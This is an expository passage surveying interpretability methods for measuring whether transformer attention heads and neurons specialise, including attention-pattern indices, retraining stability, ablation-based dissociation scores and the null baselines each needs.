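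Researchers named the best-known types of attention head after what they attend to. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found three types in translation models. Positional heads gave their highest weight to a particular neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. The third type was a head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Voita and colleagues could then prune most of the remaining heads with little loss in performance. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found heads that linked direct objects to their verbs and nouns to their determiners.

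Both groups used a stricter baseline than uniform attention. In English, "the" usually comes one or two words before its noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token will often link a noun to its "the" without tracking grammar. Voita and colleagues therefore called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of always guessing the most common distance between the two words.

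Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how induction heads form. They scored each head for the induction pattern on repeated random text, where neither grammar nor meaning can produce a high score. The heads formed during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using information from earlier in their input. The evidence linking the heads to this improvement was causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones.

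Later work made these types look less distinct. *The Heads Hypothesis* (Pande, 2021) tests BERT's heads for four roles: attending to nearby tokens, to grammatically related ones, to the same block of text, or to delimiters such as the separator. A head receives a role only if its mean score over many inputs passes a statistical test, because a few unusual sentences can distort a simple average. Many heads had several roles. The overlap between local and syntactic heads ranged from about 42% to 89% across four language tasks, and 73% of heads counted as delimiter heads. But these scores use the uniform baseline, which a previous-token head can beat in both the local and the syntactic test, so some of the overlap probably reflects English word order rather than heads with two functions.

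Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, which has only 24 heads, one head in layer 3 directed an average of 76% of its attention from "lamb" to the word before it, 3.7 standard deviations above the average head.

They then subtracted the attention that each head gives to previous tokens in general. The layer-3 head still attended more to the disambiguating word, which would normally count as strong evidence of specialisation. But when they inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". So it had been attending to the previous position, although more strongly for some words than others. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Neither head generalised to sentences in which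 a verb settles the meaning, such as "He swung the bat".

In the larger Pythia-410M, eleven heads passed the subtraction test, and a few heads attended to the informative word regardless of its position and whether it was a noun or a verb. A label for a head's function is reliable only to the extent that researchers have tested other explanations. Rivière and Trott did not test unambiguous nouns, as in "marinated pork", so even the best heads in Pythia-410M may respond to any informative modifier, whether or not it resolves an ambiguity.

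### Object and background heads

The study by He and colleagues uses a target that varies from image to image, namely the object in a photograph. They add up the attention that each patch $j$ receives from all other patches and itself, $r_h(j) = \sum_i a_{ij}$, and ask how well this number separates object patches from background patches. Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen object patch $j^+$ receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch $j^-$, with ties counted as half:

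$$\text{AUROC}_h = P\big(r_h(j^+) > r_h(j^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(r_h(j^+) = r_h(j^-)\big)$$

A head that attends more strongly to the background has an AUROC below 0.5, so each head's score is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. The SHS-Index is the average of these scores over all images, layers and heads.

He and colleagues trained two 32-layer models that differed only in their attention. The model with full attention scored 0.606, and the one with attention limited to separate windows scored 0.577. Among 16 publicly available models, the eleven with full attention scored at least 0.610 and the five with windowed attention scored at most 0.586. But all five windowed models have vision encoders of the same size and shape, so this is closer to a comparison with one windowed design than with five.

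Across eight models with different attention designs, the index also had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 22 benchmarks (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). At a later point in training, the correlation was 0.66 and no longer statistically significant. The model with the highest index performed worse than a similar model with a lower index.

The main difficulty is that the index's chance level is above 0.5, because the index takes the larger of two numbers for every image. Smoother attention maps raise it further. Suppose an image has 256 patches, a quarter of them on the object. A head that gave each patch a random amount of attention would score about 0.53 on average. If its attention varied smoothly, so that the image contained only about 16 independent regions, the average would be about 0.64. Both trained models score between these values.

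The difference between the two models could also come partly from the smoothness of their attention maps, because the windows leave grid-like patterns in the maps, and less smooth maps have a lower chance level. He and colleagues show that individual heads keep their preference for objects or background across images, which random maps would not. But a head that always attends to the centre would also show a steady preference for objects, because photographers often place their subject near the centre. Scoring each attention map against the object outlines of other images would provide a null baseline that accounts for both smoothness and this centre bias.

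### Fractional task variance

For neurons, researchers usually ask which task makes their activity vary. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained a single recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, on 20 tasks that involve abilities such as working memory and decision making. They defined a neuron's task variance, $\text{TV}_i(A)$, as how much the activity of neuron $i$ varies across the stimuli of task $A$, and compared two tasks using the fractional task variance:

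$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\text{TV}_i(A) - \text{TV}_i(B)}{\text{TV}_i(A) + \text{TV}_i(B)}$$

The index is 1 if the neuron varies only in task $A$, −1 if it varies only in task $B$, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A neuron with a variance of 9 in task $A$ and 1 in task $B$ scores 0.8. Yang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar task variances and found clusters selective for particular sets of tasks.

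Because the index is a ratio, a neuron with variances of 0.009 and 0.001 also scores 0.8, although it hardly responds to either task. Researchers therefore need to leave out nearly silent neurons. The index also depends on the choice of stimuli. If the stimuli of task $A$ cover twice the range of those of task $B$, a neuron that responds to both in the same linear way has four times the variance in task $A$. It scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6 without being specialised in any useful sense.

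### Similarity between heads

If heads divide the work, they should differ from each other. The most direct comparison treats the attention maps $A$ and $B$ of two heads as long lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}}$$

Two heads can have the same attention map and still copy different information. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all heads in BERT's last layer attend to full stops and commas in much the same way. They therefore took the dot product of each head's output vectors at every pair of tokens and examined the pairs with the highest values. These pairs differed between heads. For instance, one head matched repeated words across the whole text, while others mostly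 linked different words in the same sentence.

Some of these contrasts need a baseline. Halevi and colleagues report that in every head but one, strongly similar tokens were on average less than 50 positions apart, and describe this as a preference for short distances. But two randomly chosen positions in a text of 128 tokens are 43 positions apart on average, so an average below 50 does not show such a preference. Their finding that most strongly similar pairs fall within one sentence is better supported, because a text of this length has three or four sentences and random pairs would fall within one sentence only about a third of the time or less.

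### Whether the same heads reappear after retraining

If a type of head reflects a natural division of the work, retraining the same model from a different random start should produce it again. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* with 26 designs of small language model. They trained each design 50 times, except for the two largest, which are the same size as the smallest GPT-2 and which they trained five times each.

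The heads in a layer have no fixed order, so head 3 in one model may correspond to head 7 in another. Bali and colleagues compare a head with every head in the same layer of a retrained model, using the cosine similarity of attention maps averaged over 100 prompts. They keep the best match and average it over all the retrained models:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \cos(h, h')$$

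Here $m$ is the model that contains head $h$, $n$ runs over the other $N-1$ trained models, and $h'$ runs over the heads of model $n$ in the same layer as $h$. The cosine similarity $\cos(h,h')$ is averaged over prompts.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Most designs had a similar dip in the middle layers, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, made heads in deeper models more stable while barely changing performance. The degree to which heads reappear therefore depends partly on the choice of optimiser, which has little to do with the task.

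A head can have high stability without being specialised. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend to the first token, each will closely match a head in a retrained model. A distinctive head has only one or two possible matches, so a high stability score is harder to reach. The low scores in the middle layers therefore reflect both how distinctive the heads are and how often they reappear.

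The stability score also depends on prompt length. It fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop comes from the measure itself. In these models the first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same attention pattern there. A head that always attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token whenever there is one match only on the first token, so their cosine similarity is 0.2 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

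The residual stream was more stable than the heads, as one would expect if training can divide the same work among heads in different ways. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a different index, centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the activation space. The two indices have no common scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### A graph of similar heads

*Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of all the heads in a model, based on the similarity between them. The researchers record each head's query vectors while the model answers 400 abstract puzzles from the DRE-Bench test, then average the vectors over each answer. This produces a table for each head, with one row per puzzle.

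They compare two tables by canonical correlation. After discarding directions with little variance, the method finds one direction in each table such that the two sets of values are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. With $r$ correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_r$, the similarity of the two heads is

$$S = \sum_{q=1}^{r} \text{arctanh}(\rho_q)$$

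The function arctanh rises steeply near 1, so strong correlations count for much more than weak ones. Huang and colleagues link the 25% of pairs with the highest similarity and calculate a small-world index:

$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

$C$ measures how often a head's neighbours are also linked to each other, and $E$ is higher when short paths connect the heads. The other two terms are the values of $C$ and $E$ for random graphs in which each head has the same number of links as in the original graph. A small-world graph has tight local clusters and short paths, so its index should be above 1.

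Six Qwen and Llama models ranked in the same order by small-world index as by performance on the puzzles, measured as the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On the easier level, the index ranged from 0.92 for the weakest model to 1.82 for the strongest. The index also rose with performance across seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

This is weak evidence of a link to reasoning. The six models fall in almost the same order when sorted by number of parameters, so any property that grows with size would correlate with performance equally well. The checkpoints keep the size constant, but many properties of a model change steadily during training. On both levels of the test, the Pythia index was above 1 only at the last checkpoint, so by this measure the heads did not form a small-world graph for most of training, even as the model improved. Huang and colleagues also tested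 the graph's practical value more directly by using it to decide which weights to prune.

Canonical correlation needs its own null baseline because it picks out the directions that correlate most. If 100 directions were kept for each of two heads with unrelated random activations over 400 puzzles, their squared correlations would average 0.25, and the largest correlation would be about 0.87. The sum of the correlations also grows with the number of directions, so two heads whose queries vary in many dimensions can be linked in the graph before two heads that closely share a few directions.

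### Random groups of dimensions as a baseline

None of these indices tests whether heads are better units than any other grouping of the same numbers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on ViT-B, a vision transformer that classifies photographs. Its method, CODEC, estimates how much each hidden dimension contributes to the score of the predicted class. It moves from a baseline input to the real image in ten steps and adds up the effects of that dimension's changes on the score.

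Each attention layer of ViT-B has 12 heads of 64 dimensions. Melander and colleagues added up the contributions within each head, which gave 12 numbers per image, and measured how unequal these were using the Hoyer sparsity index. For $n$ numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it is

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_k |c_k| \,/ \sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if a single head contributes everything. If three of the twelve heads contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, it would be 0.70. Melander and colleagues then assigned the 768 dimensions at random to 12 groups of 64 and calculated the same index.

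The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The same was true when Melander and colleagues used activations instead of contributions. Individual dimensions were much more unequal, with an index that sometimes exceeded 0.5. They concluded that the heads are "minimally specialized" and that the dimensions that matter for an image are spread across the heads.

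The baseline of random groups guards against mistaking the effect of one dominant dimension for a property of a head. If one of the 768 dimensions contributes far more than all the others, the head that contains it will dominate the layer, and the index will be close to 1. But any random group that contains this dimension will also dominate, so the high score is due to the dimension rather than to how dimensions are grouped into heads. Only the difference between real and random groups is evidence that training has gathered important dimensions into particular heads.

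Studies without this baseline can easily reach the opposite conclusion. Halevi and colleagues, for example, found that each head in a layer tends to build its strongest similarities around a different token, and described this as specialisation. If a few large dimensions determine which token that is, twelve random groups of output dimensions might also favour twelve different tokens. Repeating their analysis on random groups would show whether they do.

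The studies also reach different verdicts because they measure different things. The Hoyer index detects specialisation only if some heads contribute much more than others to a given image. If one head always handled texture, another always handled shape, and every image needed both, the index could be near zero despite a perfect division of labour. Melander and colleagues also summed over all positions in the image, which removes differences in where heads attend. The SHS-Index measures those differences, but it cannot use random groups as a baseline because a head's attention weights depend on all of its query and key dimensions at once. Heads could therefore differ clearly in where they attend while contributing about equally to the result.

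Most of these measures show what a head responds to, but not whether anything in the model depends on it. Setting a head's output matrix $W_O$ to zero stops it from writing to the residual stream, but on the same input its entropy, selectivity, attention map and queries stay the same. So do the outputs that Halevi and colleagues compared, because they recorded them before this matrix. Only the contributions in CODEC would fall to zero, and even these are estimates made with the rest of the network intact.

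## Measures taken by removing components

To score specialisation by ablation, an experimenter ranks components by their importance for each of two tasks, removes the highest-ranked ones for the first task, and tests the network on both tasks. The experimenter then restores them and does the same for the second task. This gives two on-target drops in performance, measured on the task whose components were removed, and two off-target drops, measured on the other task.

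### Two scores for a dissociation

The double dissociation index (DDI), from *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, combines the four drops:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\text{on}_1, \text{on}_2) - \max(\text{off}_1, \text{off}_2),\; 0\big)$$

Suppose removing group A lowers accuracy by 0.60 on task 1 and 0.10 on task 2, while removing group B lowers it by 0.50 on task 2 and 0.15 on task 1. The smaller on-target drop is 0.50 and the larger off-target drop is 0.15, so the DDI is 0.35. Because the index uses the worst case for both on-target and off-target drops, a clean dissociation for one group cannot make up for a missing one for the other. If removing group B lowered accuracy on task 1 by 0.55 instead of 0.15, the DDI would be 0.

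The index also depends on chance accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, a model that guesses still gets about half the questions right, so the largest drop in accuracy is about 0.50. Two perfectly separate functions would then score only about 0.50, unless the experimenter expresses each drop as a share of the accuracy above chance.

The dissociation score of Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, compares the two ablations on one task at a time. If $RP_1(A)$ is the share of the original performance on task 1 that remains after removing group A, then

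$$D_1 = RP_1(B) - RP_1(A), \qquad D_2 = RP_2(A) - RP_2(B), \qquad D = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}$$

If the drops in the example are shares of the original performance, $D_1$ is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, $D_2$ is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and $D$ is 0.425. Li and colleagues count a double dissociation when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both positive, and count it as distinct when $D$ is also at least 0.10.

When ablations are compared within a task, it doesn't matter if one task is more fragile than another. But the score can be positive even if both ablations damage every task. A positive score is also nearly guaranteed as long as the ranking works at all, because removing the heads ranked highest for a task should damage it more than removing heads chosen for another task.

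### Specialised heads in fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models, including three sizes of BERT, on pairs of tasks drawn from a set of five. To rank the heads, they multiplied each head's output by a factor $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and calculated how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ reacts to a small change in it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

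They then zeroed the outputs of the top 30% of heads for each task (43 heads in the standard BERT). Every pair of tasks showed a double dissociation by their definition, in all seven models. In the standard BERT, four of the ten pairs reached 0.10. For comparison, they trained only the output layers on top of a frozen BERT. Only one pair scored above 0.05 in that setup, and the average was about 0.06 lower. Much of the separation must therefore have developed during fine-tuning.

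One of their task pairs shows how far the two scores can disagree. One task was to sort news items into four topics, and the other was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Removing the heads for the question task lowered accuracy on that task from 91% to 53%, and on the news task only from 94% to 92%. Removing the heads for the news task lowered accuracy to 86% on the news task and 65% on the question task. The dissociation score is 0.101, which counts as distinct. The DDI is 0, because removing the news heads lowered accuracy about three times as much on the question task as on the news task. Correcting for chance does not change this result.

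The same pattern appears in a BERT model that Li and colleagues trained on all five tasks at once. The table shows its percentage accuracy on three of the tasks.

| Heads removed | Question task | News topics | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Random 30% | 85.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Top 30% for the question task | 57.5 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Top 30% for news topics | 69.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
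| Top 30% for sentiment | 74.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 |

Performance on each task drops most when the heads ranked highest for it are removed. But removing the top sentiment heads lowers the score on the question task by 16 points and on the sentiment task by only 10, while removing random heads lowers the question score by 5. Many of the top-ranked heads evidently matter for all the tasks. Any two of the five tasks share between 58% and 84% of their top heads, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 30%.

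Specialisation was weaker between similar tasks. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of tasks in four ways, and the dissociation score fell as similarity rose on all four. For one measure, they used sentence representations from models fine-tuned on each task to predict brain scans of people reading.

The format of the input could have produced this result, since three of the tasks use two sentences and two use one. In BERT, task pairs with different formats scored 0.127 on average, against 0.030 for pairs with the same format. Li and colleagues therefore made a two-sentence version of the news task, in which the model judges whether two items have the same topic. The score rose only from 0.101 to 0.106 when paired with the question task and from 0.035 to 0.041 when paired with sentiment, so format is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the trend is based on ten pairs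 from only five tasks, and all the similarity measures depend on the models used to calculate them.

### Pruning heads, weights and neurons

Researchers first removed heads to find out how many a model could do without. Michel, Levy and Neubig used the importance score above, which they introduced in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), to prune the least important heads first. They found that models could lose many heads with little effect. In the same year, Voita and colleagues attached a learned gate to each head of a translation model and penalised open gates during training. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, with almost no loss of quality. These results established that many heads are redundant, but not that the remaining heads serve separate functions.

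*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) tests for modularity by removing single weights instead of heads. The researchers froze a trained network and learned a mask for each task, a set of zeros and ones that keeps only the weights the task needs. Comparing masks shows which weights two tasks share. The networks tended to use different weights for different functions, but they often also used different weights for the same function in different contexts.

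Later experiments pruned Meta's OPT and Galactica language models to remove the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict other text, and the reverse. Separability was scored as 0% if both abilities declined at the same rate and 100% if one disappeared before the other began to decline. The larger models scored about 65–75%. Even these models scored only 20–35% when the task was to separate Python from code in general, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues found for similar tasks.

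In these experiments, pruning feed-forward neurons separated the two abilities better than pruning attention did, which suggested that attention heads are more task-general. However, the comparison was somewhat biased against attention. A feed-forward neuron in the OPT models is either active or inactive, so counting how often it is active on each kind of text gives a natural ranking. The numbers inside an attention head have no such threshold, so the experiments used a cruder method to rank them. The experiments also did not change the attention weights, so they could not test whether heads specialise in where they attend.

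Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, pruned only feed-forward neurons. They ranked neurons by comparing their average activity on a target dataset with their activity on general data, then removed neurons until accuracy on the target had fallen by a set amount. In the language model Mistral 7B, removing the neurons for code lowered next-token accuracy on code to 78% of its original value. Accuracy stayed at 98% on Wikipedia and 99% on biology texts, but fell to 86% on StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions.

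Some removals were less selective. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers lowered accuracy to 78% of its original value on philosophy papers, but to 44% on proceedings of the European Parliament. Detecting this required testing many kinds of text.

Pochinkov and colleagues also repeated the selection in models with random weights. Some of the classes or texts that shared many selected neurons in the trained models also did so in the random ones. A shared set of neurons can therefore reflect similar inputs, because two kinds of text with similar words will activate similar neurons even in an untrained network.

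### What to put in a component's place

Li and colleagues set the output of removed heads to zero. One limitation of ablation, according to Kadem and Zheng (2026) in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, is that later layers do not normally receive such values. Suppose a head adds between 4.9 and 5.1 in some direction of the residual stream on every input. The head carries almost no information, but later layers have adapted to an offset of about 5, which zero ablation removes.

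Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average of 5, which changes the stream by at most 0.1. This removes only the part of the head's output that varies with the input. But the average can also be a value that later layers never normally receive from the head. For example, if a head always writes either −1 or +1, its average is 0.

A third option is to take the replacement from a chosen second prompt. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used this method to find out which of the 448 heads in the language model Qwen3-1.7B are needed to retrieve a fact from a long text, so that they could keep ordinary attention for those heads and give the others a more efficient form. Their second prompt is identical to the first, except that the answer is replaced by another of the same type and length, such as a different number. The model therefore produces all the replacement values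 on natural inputs.

Let $m$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the substitute, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The importance of head $h$ is

$$\text{IE}_h = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{replaced}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $m_{\text{replaced}}$ comes from the original prompt with only this head's output replaced, and $m_{\text{altered}}$ from the second prompt. If $m$ is 8 on the original prompt, −8 on the altered one and 7.2 after the replacement, the head's importance is 0.8/16 = 0.05. Tan and colleagues call a head critical if it scores at least 0.01. They found 29 critical heads, about 6.5% of the total, and 407 that scored below 0.005. Ten layers contained both kinds.

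This method detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that helps locate the number but gives the same output whatever the number is would score close to zero, even if the model would fail without it.

### How many components to remove

An ablation's result also depends on how much the experimenter removes. Li and colleagues removed 30% of heads for every task, and they note that choosing a separate percentage for each pair would have given higher scores. Their score must be zero when no heads are removed, because there is no damage, and when all heads are removed, because the two groups are then identical. A low score at 30% could mean that the heads are not specialised, or that the specialised group is much smaller or larger than 30% of heads.

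One remedy is to remove components step by step and report performance at each step. Tan and colleagues removed heads in order of importance and tested whether the model could still retrieve the fact. Accuracy collapsed after they removed only the top few heads, about 1% of the total, but stayed nearly perfect when they removed the same number of random heads. An experimenter who instead reports only the percentage with the highest score should also search for the best percentage for the random controls.

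Another remedy, used by Pochinkov and colleagues, is to hold the drop in target performance constant instead of the number of components removed. If every ablation lowers performance on its own target by 20%, the off-target drops are easier to compare. The size of the target drop still matters. In their vision transformer, pruning was much less selective when they aimed for a drop of 80% than for one of 50%.

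### General damage mistaken for specific damage

The most common control is to remove random heads, but this tests only whether the chosen heads are important. Tan and colleagues found that their top heads matter far more for retrieval than random heads do. They measured nothing else, so the heads may also matter for other tasks. In the table above, removing the heads chosen for sentiment also damaged the question task far more than removing random heads did.

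Random heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones. Tan and colleagues built several versions of their model in which a quarter of the heads kept ordinary attention, and retrained each one. The model retrieved 33% of single facts from very long texts when they chose this quarter at random from the whole network, and 65% when they chose it at random within each layer. Choosing the top-ranked heads also gave 65% within each layer, but 82% across the whole network. On this test, the ranking helped only when it also determined how many heads in each layer kept ordinary attention.

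Showing that damage is specific requires off-target tests. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive an image and a text supporting different answers, along with an instruction about which to use. They ranked heads by how far each shifts the model towards the answer the instruction calls for. They then set the top heads to zero at the instruction tokens, using examples the model had originally answered correctly. Removing the top 40 heads, about 5% of the total, reduced correct use of the text by around 60%, while removing 40 random heads had little effect.

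Removing the top 30 heads barely affected the model's general abilities. Its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 63.3% on a test of reading text in images, but fell from 68.3% to 66.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 66.4% to 65.3% on a test of following instructions. These tests cover the removal of up to 30 heads, not the 40 whose removal produced the 60% drop, though removing 30 already caused a substantial drop.

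Zhang and colleagues also found that following the text and following the image depend on largely different heads. Showing a double dissociation would require removing each group of heads and testing both abilities each time. They also strengthened heads instead of removing them. Multiplying the outputs of the top 30 heads corrected up to about 60% of the cases in which the model had used the wrong source, and doing the same to random heads had a smaller effect.

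An off-target test is useful only if the model can do the task before anything is removed. A model that already scores close to guessing will appear to be spared whatever the experimenter removes. After Pochinkov and colleagues removed the neurons for code, Mistral's score on abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original value. Their percentages fit a rise from 28 to 33 correct answers out of 100, on a four-choice test where guessing gives about 25.

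### Matched control conditions

General benchmarks differ from the target task in many ways at once. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used controls that each change less. Their target task gives a model a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. The first control keeps the record but asks for the website's category. The second keeps the record but asks what "IP" stands for. The third drops the record and asks an arithmetic question. They set each head to zero in turn and measured the drop $\Delta$ in the log-probability of the correct answer:

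$$\text{Sel}(h) = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \frac{\Delta_{\text{category}} + \Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + \Delta_{\text{arithmetic}}}{3}$$

In each of five models, they kept the 20 heads with the strongest causal effect on retrieval among those with positive selectivity. Requiring positive selectivity is lenient because the measure averages over the three controls. For example, a head passes with a selectivity of about 0.03 if removing it lowers performance by 0.30 on the target, 0.80 on one control and nothing on the other two. Subtracting the largest control drop instead of the average, as the DDI does with its off-target drops, would exclude this head.

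Kadir and colleagues then trained a detector to recognise whether the model was retrieving network information from the outputs of these 20 heads. It was almost perfect on the standard test, but in all five models it also signalled retrieval every time they asked for an IP address without supplying a record, so it was responding to the wording of the question. A second filter removed heads whose outputs also signalled retrieval when a prompt only mentioned network terms, leaving between one and nine heads per model. The false alarm rate on questions without a record then fell from 100% to zero in the three Qwen models but stayed at 100% in the two Gemma models.

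The remaining heads are probably not specific to network information either. Kadir and colleagues added other fields to the record, such as a hardware address, and found that the same heads helped to retrieve those too. In four of the five models, the detector also reacted when the model had to find a flight's gate number. The heads' function may be better described as "copying a short item from the context". The controls could not reveal this because none of them required the model to copy anything else.

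### Redundancy and self-repair

The hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a removed one, makes small drops in performance hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that backup heads, which take over only after the usual head is removed, create an appearance of redundancy that does not exist in normal operation.

Redundancy usually hides specialisation by shrinking the performance drop on the task a component serves, but it can also create a false dissociation. If two tasks normally rely on the same heads but only the second task has backups, removing those heads will harm the first task and spare the second.

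One remedy is to prevent later heads from reacting. When Tan and colleagues replace a head's output, they hold the outputs of all later attention layers at their original values. The measured effect is then closer to the head's own contribution, although feed-forward layers can still respond. This method misses any head that works by supplying information to later heads, so Tan and colleagues find those heads separately, by replacing only what earlier heads send to the critical ones. For someone who wants to disable a behaviour in a working model, however, the relevant drop is the one measured without holding later heads fixed, because the other heads will be free to compensate.

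Removing heads in groups is another remedy, as the ablation of a whole community in GPT-2 illustrated. Kadir and colleagues built such groups one head at a time, always adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. This can reveal the importance of a head that takes over when another is removed. They searched only among the 30 heads that did the most damage when removed alone, so the method would still miss a backup that does nothing until other heads fail.

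In each model, this search and the original ranking shared only three to five heads, yet removing either group did equal damage. Kadir and colleagues take this as evidence that their finding does not depend on the search method. It also means neither list can be the definitive set of retrieval heads.

Finally, an experimenter can add a component's output instead of removing it. Kadir and colleagues took the outputs of the selected heads at the last token of a retrieval prompt and inserted them into a prompt with the same record but a question about the website's category. In Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the log-probability of the requested domain name or IP address by 9.35 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 11,500. Inserting the outputs of random heads lowered the log-probability by about 1 nat. The reverse test, which replaced the selected heads' outputs in the retrieval prompt,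 lowered it by 0.10 nats. In most of the other models, the reverse test had almost no effect.

Such a small effect may mean that other heads can supply the answer, but it may also result from the choice of measure. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one's logit is 9 higher than the other's. An ablation that reduces this difference to 6 removes a third of it, but lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by only about 0.002 nats. Tan and colleagues therefore measure the logit difference directly.

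## Whether the cheaper measures predict the effect of removal

Ablation takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 attention heads, so removing each one in turn takes 5,120 passes over the test questions, and removing every pair takes about 13 million. Attention patterns, correlated activations and weight-based communities are much faster to compute. Kadem and Zheng describe the usual compromise, in which researchers use attention patterns to form hypotheses and ablation to test them. This saves work only if the heads researchers pick out with a faster measure are usually heads the model needs. Several recent studies have checked this by applying both methods to the same models.

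### Clustering heads and removing the cluster

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Yongzhong Xu studied three language models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of 64 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Xu looked for groups of heads that tend to be focused on the same texts, then tested two such groups in Pythia, two in OLMo and one in OLMoE by removing them.

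For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position. A value near 1 means the head is focused on a single token. Xu then gave each head a state $s_i$ of +1 on the half of the texts where it was most focused, and −1 on the other half. Every head is therefore +1 equally often, so the only information in the states is how often heads are +1 on the same texts.

Two heads may coincide only because both of them follow a third. To allow for this, Xu fitted an Ising model, which estimates a coupling $J_{ij}$ for each pair of heads while taking all the other heads into account:

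$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{other heads}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\left(h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} s_j\right)}}$$

Here $h_i$ is head $i$'s own tendency to be focused. If $J_{ij}$ is 0.3 and nothing else influences head $i$, its probability of being focused is 65% when head $j$ is focused and 35% when it is not. Spectral clustering then divided the heads into groups of strongly coupled heads.

Xu's name for the final step is a closure test. It sets the outputs of one group to zero and does the same to five random sets of the same size. With $\Delta$ as the change in loss, the result is

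$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

A group passes if removing it raises the loss, lowers accuracy and lowers the logit of the correct token, and at least one of these effects is clearly larger than the effect of removing the random sets. The table gives the results for the loss. In the random text, a pair of tokens appears once, the first token appears again at the end, and the model has to predict the second.

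| Model and text | Heads removed | Loss before | Change in loss | Average change, random sets | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, natural text | 10 | 6.03 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 | 5.96 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 |
| OLMo, random text | 5 | 9.47 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 |
| Pythia, random text | 25 | 9.92 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 |
| OLMoE, 637 natural texts | 22 | 4.20 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 |
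| OLMoE, the other 1,363 texts | 22 | 7.65 | −1.25 | −0.20 | −12.9 |

The clearest success was with OLMo on natural text. Removing ten heads from its first two layers lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while each of the five random removals slightly reduced the loss. Xu counts all four tests on the two ordinary transformers as passes, one of them weak.

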